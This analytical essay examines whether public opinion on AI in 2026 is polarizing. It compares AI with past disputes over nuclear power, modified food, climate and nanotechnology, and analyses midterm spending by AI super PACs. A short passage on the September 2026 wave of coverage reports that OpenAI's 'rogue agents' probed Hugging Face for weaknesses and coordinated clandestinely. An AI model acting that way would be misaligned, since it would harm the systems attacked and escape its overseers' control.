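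Counting topics does not show whether a platform has split into groups, because that depends on who interacts with whom. Suppose 60 percent of the accounts that post about AI favor it and 40 percent oppose it, and both groups share posts equally often. If they shared at random, 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, of shares would stay within a group. If the actual figure were 90 percent, a standard measure of separation would be

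(0.90 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.79,

where 0 means no more separation than chance and 1 means that nobody shares anything from the other group.

Hostility requires a separate measure, such as the proportion of replies between the groups that contain insults. Two groups that constantly trade insults would have high hostility but low separation, if separation is measured by replies instead of shares. Anthis and colleagues measured neither hostility nor separation. The earlier study of influential Twitter accounts also relied on the opinions people posted, not on who replied to whom, and prominent accounts are more likely than ordinary ones to have taken a side.

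### The wave of September 2026

Sinha writes that safety concerns took over public discussion of AI in September 2026, as they have about once a year since the 2023 pause letter. He names two triggers, the security incident at Hugging Face and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade." Trump's "super intelligence" speech to the UN followed on September 22.

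OpenAI had already announced a training pause over the Hugging Face incident in August, but new reports kept it in the news. One was a Reuters article of September 16 about how OpenAI's "rogue agents" had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. The timing of a wave of coverage may therefore depend as much on when reporters learn of something as on when it happens.

Coxon's warning and Trump's speech were both based on the assumption that AI would be extremely powerful, but their conclusions were opposite. Reporters also wrote of the agents' "clandestine coordination," another metaphor that Sinha criticizes. His account is one critic's reading of the coverage, not a count. Still, it suggests that a reader that month could easily have seen the claim that AI is powerful without the claim that governments should limit it, since the president was making the first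 claim and rejecting the second.

Coxon's warning should persuade a wary listener more than an executive's would, because Coxon gave up a job. But a departing researcher may also hope for a book contract or a new post.

The polls already described do not show that the wave changed opinion. Support for more regulation rose 6 points between the two Navigator Research surveys, but ten months of other news separated them. AP-NORC polled on September 24–28, just after Trump's speech, and Pew asked about concern and excitement in June, but their questions differed, so comparing the results cannot reveal a change. Even two identical polls of 1,000 people each, one in August and one in October, could reliably detect only a shift of more than about 4 points.

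News coverage can also affect how much people think about an issue without changing their opinion of it. Communication researchers call this agenda setting. After September, a voter who had always been somewhat worried about AI might have started asking candidates about it while still giving pollsters the same answer.

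## What happened with nuclear power, modified food, climate and nanotechnology

The split that the squeeze claim describes had not fully formed by 2026, so polls about AI cannot show how a deep and lasting split would affect safety advocates. Earlier disputes offer some evidence, because most of them included people in roughly the position safety advocates are in now. These people accepted the technology, or the science behind a warning, but wanted tighter rules or a different remedy than the loudest people on either side wanted.

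We can check whether opinion on nuclear power, genetically modified food, climate change and nanotechnology split, whether it divided along party lines, and what happened to the people in the middle. These four are not a random sample, because people remember the issues that caused fights. Nanotechnology is the exception, since researchers warned of a fight over it that never happened.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

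On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and nearby residents left their homes. Journalists already had several ways of presenting nuclear power, which the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani compared in a 1989 study of American news and commentary. They called each one a frame, meaning a central idea people use to understand an issue. In the progress frame, reactors are the next step in technological development. In the runaway frame, people have started something they can no longer control. In the public accountability frame, the blame lies with companies and officials who answer to nobody. In the devil's bargain frame, nuclear power has real benefits but will cause terrible harm later.

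Big Think's *Going Nuclear* says that after the Three Mile Island accident, journalists relied mainly on the runaway and accountability frames. *Time* magazine put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare." The runaway frame is close to the argument that people could lose control of AI. Someone who accepts reactors but wants other people to run them better could use the accountability or devil's bargain frame, but that position was easy to mistake for opposition. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that adapts Gamson and Modigliani's method, lists the devil's bargain among the themes of anti-nuclear rhetoric, although the idea is ambivalent.

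The Three Mile Island accident changed opinion quickly, and about half of the change then wore off. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the ten months after the accident. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point soon after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared for a while around the time the presidential commission on the accident published its findings in October, and was 12 points in January 1980.

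Some of the turn against nuclear power came before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, five months earlier, 56 percent of Americans opposed having a plant in their own community and 35 percent favored it, a sharp reversal of previous results. The accident reassured some people because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while others believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Plous later found the same disagreement in an experiment using descriptions of a contained breakdown.

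A yes-or-no question made it look as if the country had split down the middle. Other questions gave a different picture:

- Between 15 and 20 percent of people wanted to shut every plant permanently and build no more. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll with a slightly higher figure, in which 23 percent wanted all plants closed and 60 percent did not.
- Only 25 percent preferred nuclear power to burning coal.
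- About one person in three chose "haven't made up their mind yet" when a pollster offered it.
- Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions had answers.
- Only 21 to 26 percent objected to the government licensing more plants if it insisted on better safety standards.

Majorities accepted each of two seemingly opposite policies, a halt and more licenses, when the question mentioned safety. If at least 67 percent approved of the halt and at least 74 percent did not object to the licenses, at least 41 percent held both views, by the same arithmetic that applies to AI polls. This assumes that the polls measured the same public. These people wanted nuclear power only if it became safer, which is close to what many safety advocates want for AI.

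The two camps did grow a little between 1978 and the summer of 1979. Sympathy for the antinuclear movement rose 4 points and lack of sympathy rose half a point, while the neutral share fell 9 points from 44 percent. The larger change came later. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* describes an analysis of 26 years of polls in which Rosa, a Washington State researcher, found that opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s. Rosa linked much of this to the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe and found that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had little effect. If that is right, people's fear of the weapons spread to the power plants, and military uses of AI could likewise change opinion about commercial AI.

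The belief that plants had become safer did not restore public support either. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* covers an Associated Press poll taken twenty years after the accident, in which 60 percent of adults thought plants had become safer. Support for nuclear power was 45 percent, down 10 points in a decade, and half still thought a serious accident was likely.

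Party made some difference to support for nuclear power. According to Common Dreams (2016), a Gallup poll that year found that 53 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats favored nuclear energy, down from 68 and 42 percent a year earlier. By the measure of sorting used for AI, party accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in support in 2015 and 4 percent in 2016. Support fell more among Republicans, so the gap between the parties narrowed.

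### The watchdog that answered "neither"

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group founded in 1969, is the closest thing in the nuclear dispute to an AI safety organization. In 1977, two years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, it published a critique of the government's Reactor Safety Study. According to Fairewinds, an organization critical of nuclear power, the government had treated the study as definitive proof that reactors were safe.

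The Union of Concerned Scientists did not ask for an end to nuclear power. Lochbaum (2008), who directed its nuclear safety project after more than 17 years in the industry, told members of the House of Representatives that the group was "neither an opponent nor a supporter of nuclear power." *Nuclear Power*, a page the Union published in the years after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, gives the same answer to the question of whether the group is for or against it. The Union still had to answer this question after four decades, which suggests that many people were still asking it. Tegmark describes a similar experience with people who want to know whether he is a boomer or a doomer.

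Supporters of nuclear power often counted the Union of Concerned Scientists among its opponents. Bailey (2018), in *Union of Concerned Scientists For Nukes!*, treated the group as a former opponent that had finally recognized that it needed nuclear power to reach its climate goals. Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, described the group's views on nuclear energy as "on the fringe of the debate."

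This fits the third premise of the squeeze claim, but people did not need to belong to a camp to mistake the Union for an opponent of nuclear power. The Union called nuclear power inherently hazardous, warned that terrorists would find plants attractive targets, and argued that public subsidies had kept the industry in business. A watchdog mostly publishes complaints, and someone who read only those could reasonably have made that mistake. AI safety groups have the same problem if the public hears from them only when something goes wrong.

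The Union's reputation did not prevent stricter rules. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, paused new licenses for several months. It then required better operator training, clearer control-room instruments and detailed emergency plans. The industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. Regulators acted after the accident when earlier criticism had not moved them, so nobody can say how much the Union's arguments contributed to these changes.

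Many Americans between the two sides would have accepted more nuclear plants under better standards. They got the standards, but utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades. The cost of stricter rules contributed to this, but utilities had begun canceling orders before the accident, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast.

### Modified food and opposition without parties

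Scientists insert or alter genes in genetically modified crops, for example to keep tomatoes fresh longer. These crops reached American shops in the 1990s, and many people have disliked them ever since. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans in 2013, using a sample that matched the population in age, gender and income. After they removed inattentive and inconsistent respondents, 64 percent of the remaining 803 opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals.

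Opponents of modified food came from across the political spectrum. When Scott and colleagues predicted support for legal restrictions from a range of characteristics, political orientation had a standardized coefficient of −0.046, too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that people on the left and right prefer natural food for different reasons, with some feeling connected to nature and others feeling responsible for God's creation. The widest gap was between scientists and the public. In a Pew survey they cite, 88 percent of scientists thought modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public.

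Most of the opposition also seemed to be unconditional. Scott and colleagues asked people whether they would ban genetic engineering even if its benefits were very large and its risks small. Forty-six percent of the sample, or 71 percent of opponents, said yes. Another 19 percent of the sample opposed it but would weigh the risks and benefits, and 36 percent did not oppose it. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, reports a later survey in which 93.1 percent of opponents in France and 87.4 percent in Germany were unconditionally opposed.

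If many AI opponents think this way, they could be unreliable allies for safety advocates, whose demands are usually conditional. Someone who wants AI gone regardless of its benefits has no reason to support a testing requirement that lets companies release a model once it passes.

But the answers were probably less absolute than they sounded. Scott and colleagues asked the same people about fishing that kills dolphins, and 72 percent said they opposed that absolutely too, so the question may mostly measure strong disapproval. Many opponents of modified food probably eat it, since modified corn and soybeans are in a large share of packaged food. *No Absolutism Here*, a reply published in the same journal in 2016, argues that the supposed absolutists were worried about harm. In its reanalysis, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in their moral judgments as disgust did.

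The survey's results partly support the critics. Support for restrictions was 0.53 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of perceived risk, and 0.14 higher for each standard deviation of disgust. Scott and colleagues anticipate this criticism, arguing that disgust can make people see more risk. In a model that allowed for this, the total effect of disgust rose to 0.34, still below the 0.55 for perceived risk.

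Scott and colleagues also tested whether arguments could weaken absolute opposition. In a pilot study of 355 people, some rated ten arguments for modified food before stating their position and others did so afterward. Absolute opposition was 29 percent among those who rated the arguments first and 35 percent among the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and Scott and colleagues concluded that arguments do not reliably shift such opposition. With so few people, however, the margin of error was about 10 points either way, so the arguments may have had a considerable effect that the study missed.

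The strongest opponents of modified food score lower than other people on tests of science and genetics but rate their own understanding of the subject higher. A public education campaign would have trouble reaching them because they do not think they need it. The pattern is not as clear for climate change, probably because people's views on it depend more on their political group than on what they know.

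The people in between included the supporters of golden rice, which is genetically modified to produce a source of vitamin A, a nutrient many poor children lack. Nonprofit groups had developed it, but that was not enough to separate it from the companies that people distrusted, and opponents strongly resisted programs to give it to farmers in Africa and Asia. In the pilot study, arguments about helping the world's poor were among the most persuasive, but moral opponents rated them below the middle of the scale.

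Similar unease led to very different rules in the European Union and the US. The EU requires approval before anyone sells a modified food, and a label when modified material makes up more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient. By 2015, eight member countries had also barred farmers from growing particular modified crops. In the US, companies consult the Food and Drug Administration voluntarily before selling a modified crop. Labeling rules came only in 2016, when Vermont's law took effect. Within weeks, Congress preempted it with a national law that blocks states from making their own labeling rules. The national law requires disclosure but lets companies use a scannable code instead of words.

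Europeans were somewhat more hostile to modified food than Americans, but that alone hardly explains the difference. In the US neither party adopted the issue, which kept it out of partisan conflict but also meant that few politicians would gain from acting on a widespread worry. This gives some support to the view that public agreement achieves little without organizations and leaders to use it, which is the rival to the squeeze claim.

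### Climate change and the widening party gap

Climate change is the dispute that safety advocates have the most reason to fear repeating. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, analyzed ten national Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. The table shows the share of people who thought the effects of global warming had already begun. The last row applies the measure of sorting used for AI, assuming the parties are equal in size.

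| | 2001 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (%) | 67 | 75 |
| Conservatives (%) | 49 | 30 |
| All adults (%) | 54 | 50 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans (points) | 11 | 41 |
| Variation due to party (%) | 1 | 17 |

The national figure barely changed, so it didn't show the widening political gap. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), a follow-up study, found that the gap had continued to widen.

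The party gap on global warming was wider among people who said they understood the subject very well. Among those who said they understood it less well, 62 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans thought its effects had begun, a gap of 18 points. Among those who said they understood it very well, the shares were 79 and 37 percent, a gap of 42 points. Some people may have overestimated their understanding. The gap was also wider among people with a college degree, but the difference was smaller. The share who thought the effects had begun was 19 points higher among Democrats with a degree than among those without one, and 5 points higher among Republicans.

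McCright and Dunlap also trace how politicians and organizations divided before the public did. Global warming reached the national agenda in the late 1980s. Around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit, conservative foundations and think tanks, with help from coal and oil companies, began to attack the scientific evidence. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders challenged climate science as well. Reporters who tried to present both sides gave a small number of dissenting scientists more attention than their evidence deserved. When George W. Bush took office in 2001, politicians and organizations had been fighting over the issue for about a decade, but Republicans and Democrats among the public were still only 11 points apart on whether warming had begun.

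The order of events therefore fits the view that elites divided first and the public followed. But the polls begin in 2001, so they cannot show how wide the gap was in the early 1990s, and Democrats had long been more concerned than Republicans about the environment in general. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar patterns for other environmental problems. So the gap on warming may have been part of a wider realignment and not only the result of a campaign against climate science. AI has arrived after that realignment, when the parties already disagree about most things, which could make opinion on AI split along party lines faster.

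### Whose statements moved Republicans

If elites caused the gap, it matters which ones. McCright and Dunlap stress the conservative organizations that spread doubt. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, give more weight to Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into one measure of climate skepticism, yearly from 1986 and quarterly from 2001, and used software to measure news coverage over the same period. Statements from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans.

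Merkley and Stecula interpret this as a backlash, in which Republicans who hear a prominent Democrat such as Al Gore call for action on warming become more doubtful because of who is calling. Two trends can rise together for some other reason, so they also tested for causation in an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were not a random sample of the country.

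Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives doubt scientists. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Tesler found that people's views on warming changed with what politicians were saying at different times, in different countries and in experiments. People who doubt evolution presumably learned to from other sources, such as church, and politicians could add little.

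The two explanations of the climate gap are compatible. Conservative organizations could have supplied the reasons for doubt, and Democratic politicians could have made doubting a way to be a good Republican. The second explanation is more troubling for safety advocates because it concerns their own allies. A Democratic leader who campaigned on the danger of losing control of AI might win over Democrats and lose Republicans who already agreed. Tappin and colleagues' experiment is somewhat reassuring, since partisans still responded to arguments that their leader rejected. But people could respond to arguments in this way and still react against the other party's leaders.

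Most of the people in between on climate change were conservatives who accepted the science but preferred market solutions, and companies that wanted to adapt to new rules. After the 1997 Kyoto conference, many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science. This angered conservative activists, according to McCright and Dunlap. In 2009, eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, but the Senate never voted on it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, accepted the science, proposed a carbon tax and lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin. He had upset voters on other matters too, so it is unclear how much the carbon tax contributed to his defeat.

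Climate is the clearest case of a squeeze among the four, and it happened within the Republican Party. Republicans who accepted climate science were left with a position that many voters associated with Democrats, while Democrats who accepted it kept their standing in their own party.

### Nanotechnology and the dispute that did not happen

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the 2000s it was new and little known, which made it useful for studying how people form opinions about a technology. Polls had found that the few people who knew about it were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) uses the term "familiarity hypothesis" for the prediction that support will therefore grow as the public learns more.

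Kahan, Braman and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,862 Americans in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. Some participants received balanced information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits, and others received none. The researchers also measured participants' values on two scales, one from individualist to communitarian and the other from hierarchical (comfortable with rank and authority) to egalitarian.

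About 80 percent of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90 percent had an opinion about whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Reading information about the technology did not make participants as a whole more favorable to it. Compared with participants who received none, hierarchical individualists who read the information were more likely to think the benefits were greater, and egalitarian communitarians who read it were more likely to think the risks were greater. The earlier polls had misled people because hierarchical individualists' values explained both their greater familiarity with nanotechnology and their approval of it.

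*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes another experiment by the same group, in which participants read arguments from invented policy experts. They tended to agree with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever side that expert took. When each side had experts with a variety of values, the views of participants with different outlooks moved closer together. AI safety arguments might also divide the public less if people saw religious conservatives, union leaders and business owners on both sides of the debate.

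The remaining experiment varied which uses of nanotechnology people thought about. Mentioning consumer goods made individualists see more benefit and egalitarians see more risk, while mentioning pollution monitoring did the opposite. A message about companies making money by cleaning up the environment, which should have pleased everyone, did not unite them. Messages that presented nanotechnology as a defense against biological weapons or arsenic in groundwater made people think nanotechnology was riskier, apparently because their fear of those threats carried over to it. A company that advertises AI as protection against engineered viruses might make people see AI as riskier in the same way.

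Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and modified food, but added that conflict was not inevitable and that laboratory conditions differ from real ones. No mass dispute followed. Among a set of subjects in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, opinion had divided politically on all but nanotechnology and modified food. The set included climate change and evolution.

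There are several likely reasons why the public didn't divide over nanotechnology. It stayed out of the headlines, so most people never received the balanced information that divided the experiment's participants. Companies put it into sunscreens and coatings, where customers rarely noticed it. No major politician campaigned on it, as politicians did on climate, so voters had no party position to adopt or resist. The experiment shows that people could have divided over nanotechnology, but later history shows that this potential was not enough.

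### How AI compares

The table compares AI with the four earlier disputes. Where polls allow an estimate, the figure for party is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between Democrats and Republicans.

| Dispute | Did opinion split in two? | Variation due to party | What became of the people in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Partly, with many people undecided or in favor on conditions | 4–7% (2015–2016) | They got stricter rules, but their best-known group passed for an opponent |
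| Modified food | No, there was wide unease | Close to 0 | They got strict rules in the EU and late, weak ones in the US |
| Climate change | Yes, along party lines | 1% (2001), 17% (2010) | Republicans among them lost influence in their party |
| Nanotechnology | Only in experiments | No political division | There was no dispute to squeeze them |
| AI in 2026 | No, most people are worried or have mixed views | 0.5–6%, depending on the question | Most voters favor rules, but advocates face charges of hype and regulatory capture |

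Public opinion on AI most resembles opinion on nuclear power just after Three Mile Island, with a small enthusiastic minority, a larger minority firmly opposed, and many people who would accept the technology under better rules. The partisan divide on AI is closer to that on climate change in 2001, when the gap was small but party leaders had begun to choose sides. The climate gap grew after politicians spent years making climate change a party issue, which party leaders have not yet done with AI to the same extent.

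One reason to treat these comparisons with caution is that people have more direct experience with AI. The public does not operate nuclear reactors, and most people who eat modified corn do not know it. Most Americans use or interact with AI, and those who do so more often are less negative about it. This personal experience could leave politicians less room to shape opinion.

Experience is a poor guide to the most severe risks, however. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals learns whether it gives good recipes but almost nothing about whether a future system could escape control. People have to rely on others to judge that, as they do with climate change. The party gap is already wider on severe risks than on concern about AI in daily life, as one would expect if people rely on their party when they lack experience of their own.

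Another difference is that the makers of AI warn about it themselves. After Three Mile Island, consistent majorities believed that Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, had concealed the danger from the public. Fossil fuel companies paid for attacks on climate science. In those disputes, critics could accuse the industry of hiding a risk, and safety advocates did not have to explain why the industry agreed with them. AI companies' warnings give safety advocates support from people who know the technology well, but they also invite the objection that the warnings are hype, which had little place in the earlier disputes. Kahan's experiment with experts suggests that warnings from business leaders should help persuade people who admire business. The same warnings could have the opposite effect on people who distrust AI companies.

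The party gap on AI is also changing faster than the gap on climate change did. The climate gap grew by 30 points in nine years, or a little over 3 points a year. On Pew's question about AI in daily life, the gap moved 20 points between 2023 and 2026, or nearly 7 points a year, as Democrats became the more concerned party. At that rate, the AI gap would match the 2010 climate gap in about 2031. But party positions on AI were still unclear in 2026, and the gap could shrink again.

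AI is developing faster than these earlier technologies did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could take years to rewrite its rules because the plants it regulated would run for decades. OpenAI shelved one model in September 2026 and released a later one in November. An agency that worked at the commission's pace would finish its rules after companies had replaced the models it studied.

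## What the 2026 US elections showed about safety campaigns

The fourth premise of the squeeze claim is that the split over AI hurts safety advocacy and regulation. The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 are a test of the claim about advocacy, because they were the first in which groups with opposing views on AI spent heavily on congressional races. If the premise is right, candidates who asked for limits on powerful AI should have struggled to win votes. Most of the candidates in this group who did struggle were Republicans.

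### Three strategies

Leading the Future, the oldest of the AI super PAC networks, launched in August 2025. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts its initial funding at around $100 million. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. The network copied the crypto industry's method, which Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes as collecting a huge sum, punishing candidates who favor regulation and giving money to friendly ones in both parties.

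Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action. The group wants binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced models and expects to need both parties to get them. According to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks industry money in politics, a former congressman from each party runs the group's PAC for that party.

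Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together aim instead to make AI money so unpopular that candidates refuse it. Blavity reports that the progressive organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix lead Guardrails Alliance, with backing from tech workers and labor unions. Rob Flaherty, a former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups belong to the faction that Gage calls AI Populists. They mostly attacked candidates, whereas Public First mostly supported candidates.

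### Where the money went

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. Gage took these figures from a tracker that collects new Federal Election Commission filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Both totals are provisional because the committees' final reports were not due until December 3.

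These sums cover messages for or against particular candidates but leave out staff, lobbying and issue ads, so donors gave far more in total. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits.

The groups that wanted regulation outspent the industry on candidates by about 1.6 to 1. This is a problem for the rival to the squeeze claim, which holds that most people already agree with safety advocates and that the advocates mainly lack organizations. By 2026 they had organizations and money, at least in Washington, but they lacked a campaign about AI safety. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* notes that most of the ads from AI-funded groups were about health care, the cost of living and corruption, and did not mention AI. A voter could have seen dozens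 of them without hearing a safety argument.

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries. Sledge found that $21.3 million of this was spent for or against Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District.

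The industry gained little from Bores's defeat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, and supports a halt to data center construction. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in that explanation, and Public First's $15 million must have helped Bores too. Still, Democratic primary voters put two supporters of the RAISE Act in first and second place, and party can't explain that result because all the candidates were Democrats.

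After the primary, the industry became cautious. By late October, according to Sledge, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It lost all three competitive races it entered: Darline Graham's Senate seat in South Carolina, and House races in Montana and North Carolina.

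Graham's race was the most expensive of the three, though estimates of its cost differ. Gage found $3.2 million in the campaign filings, while press reports put it at $4.8 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline."

### Same backer, opposite results

Public First's candidates allow a closer comparison because they had the same sponsor and all favored some AI safeguards. The table lists the candidates whose results Gage reports.

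| Candidate | Party | Race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado, 8th District | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio, 7th District | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania, 7th District | Won |
| Scott Wiener | Democrat | California, 11th District | Won |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas, 35th District | Lost |
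| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama, 2nd District | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida, 25th District | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas, 9th District | Lost |

All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If party had made no difference and five of these nine candidates had won by chance, the probability of all four Democrats winning would be C(5,4)/C(9,4) = 5/126, or about 4 percent. Wiener's district is in San Francisco, where a Republican had no chance of winning. Without him, the probability is 4/56, or about 7 percent. Nine races are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the rest of that night's results.

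Ricketts, the exception, also had help from the crypto industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the industry spent almost $13.5 million opposing his challenger, the independent Dan Osborn.

The Florida race is the most informative. The safety group Public First supported the Republican, Singer, and the industry group Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won, most likely because he was a Democrat in a Democratic year.

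### How much the Democratic wave explains

Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that Democrats took both chambers of Congress, gaining more than 40 House seats and winning a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Voters were angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran, and a president's party usually loses seats in a midterm anyway.

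Every candidate the populist groups targeted in the general election lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six and Guardrails Alliance five. Both targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so their eleven wins were against ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each Republican had an even chance of losing, all nine would lose about once in 500 elections. If each had an 80 percent chance, all nine would lose about once in seven or eight, and at 90 percent, nearly two times in five. Results in a wave election also tend to move together, which makes a clean sweep even more likely.

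A group can improve its record by backing candidates who are already likely to win. White shows that Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, did this, winning all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that attacks candidates can improve its record too, by targeting those who are already likely to lose.

Crypto money also works as a rough control, since nobody was campaigning against crypto the way people were campaigning against data centers. Fairshake lost three of four competitive general elections, and all three losing candidates were Republicans. Leading the Future's three losses look unremarkable by comparison.

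Some Republicans tried to change sides on the issue and lost anyway. In August, Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said he supported a one-year halt to data center construction (Alexander 2026, *American opposition to AI grows*). A pro-AI group then spent about $1 million supporting him. Rogers lost, but it is hard to know what voters made of his position combined with the group's spending.

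The best evidence that AI affected the results is weaker than it looks. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were AI "boosters." But that figure means little without knowing how many House Republicans were boosters overall. If 80 percent were, one would expect 12 boosters among any 15 House Republicans, and the extra one could easily be chance.

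In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters said the same of other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Data centers and the cost of living also overlapped as issues. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, nearly twice what all the AI super PACs spent on candidates, and these ads typically blamed data centers for higher bills.

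Guardrails Alliance also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, who lost. The national swing toward Democrats cannot explain his defeat, though local problems unrelated to AI might.

A better test would use margins instead of wins. Researchers could predict each candidate's vote share from the district's past voting, the national swing and whether the candidate already held the seat, then check whether candidates who supported AI safeguards did better than predicted. A Republican who lost by 3 points when the prediction was a 6-point loss would count in favor of safety campaigning, even though the race would still be a loss for Public First.

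### Votes against data centers

Voters had a more direct say on data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and the industry lost 40. Some Ohio towns banned all data centers, while others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. A few measures elsewhere were only advisory. *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a count of 45 measures, also with one win for the industry.

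The industry's win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where 325 people voted against stricter reviews of large projects and 105 voted for them. The measure would not have affected a data center already under construction there. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor, who opposed the measure, also objected to reading the vote as a simple referendum on data centers.

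The 40 losses show that opposition to data centers crosses party lines, because many of these towns vote Republican. These towns are not a representative sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have already organized. But national polls also show broad opposition. By August, 75 percent of Americans opposed a data center near them, according to a survey that Alexander cites.

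Few of these opponents seem to hold the safety position. In a Fox News poll from July, people who opposed data centers mostly cited energy and water use, and far fewer cited dislike of AI. These voters would probably accept a data center that had its own power plant and recycled its water, and the companies are working on both.

Local bans could still matter to safety advocates. One town's ban moves a project to a nearby town, but hundreds of bans could slow the growth of computing power across the country. An advocate who thinks society needs more time would welcome this, even though it would slow the development of cancer-screening models as much as dangerous ones.

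### What Anthropic's money costs

When safety advocates accept money from AI companies, the candidates they support can be accused of being a company's candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which works for limits on money in politics, groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as firms buying influence over the rules that will govern them. On the right, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) uses the funding to question whether groups that warn about AI are independent. Molly White told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

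Anthropic (2026) states that its two $20 million donations to Public First Action, made in February and July, are for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence anyone's election. This restriction does not apply to the personal money of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports that he gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation.

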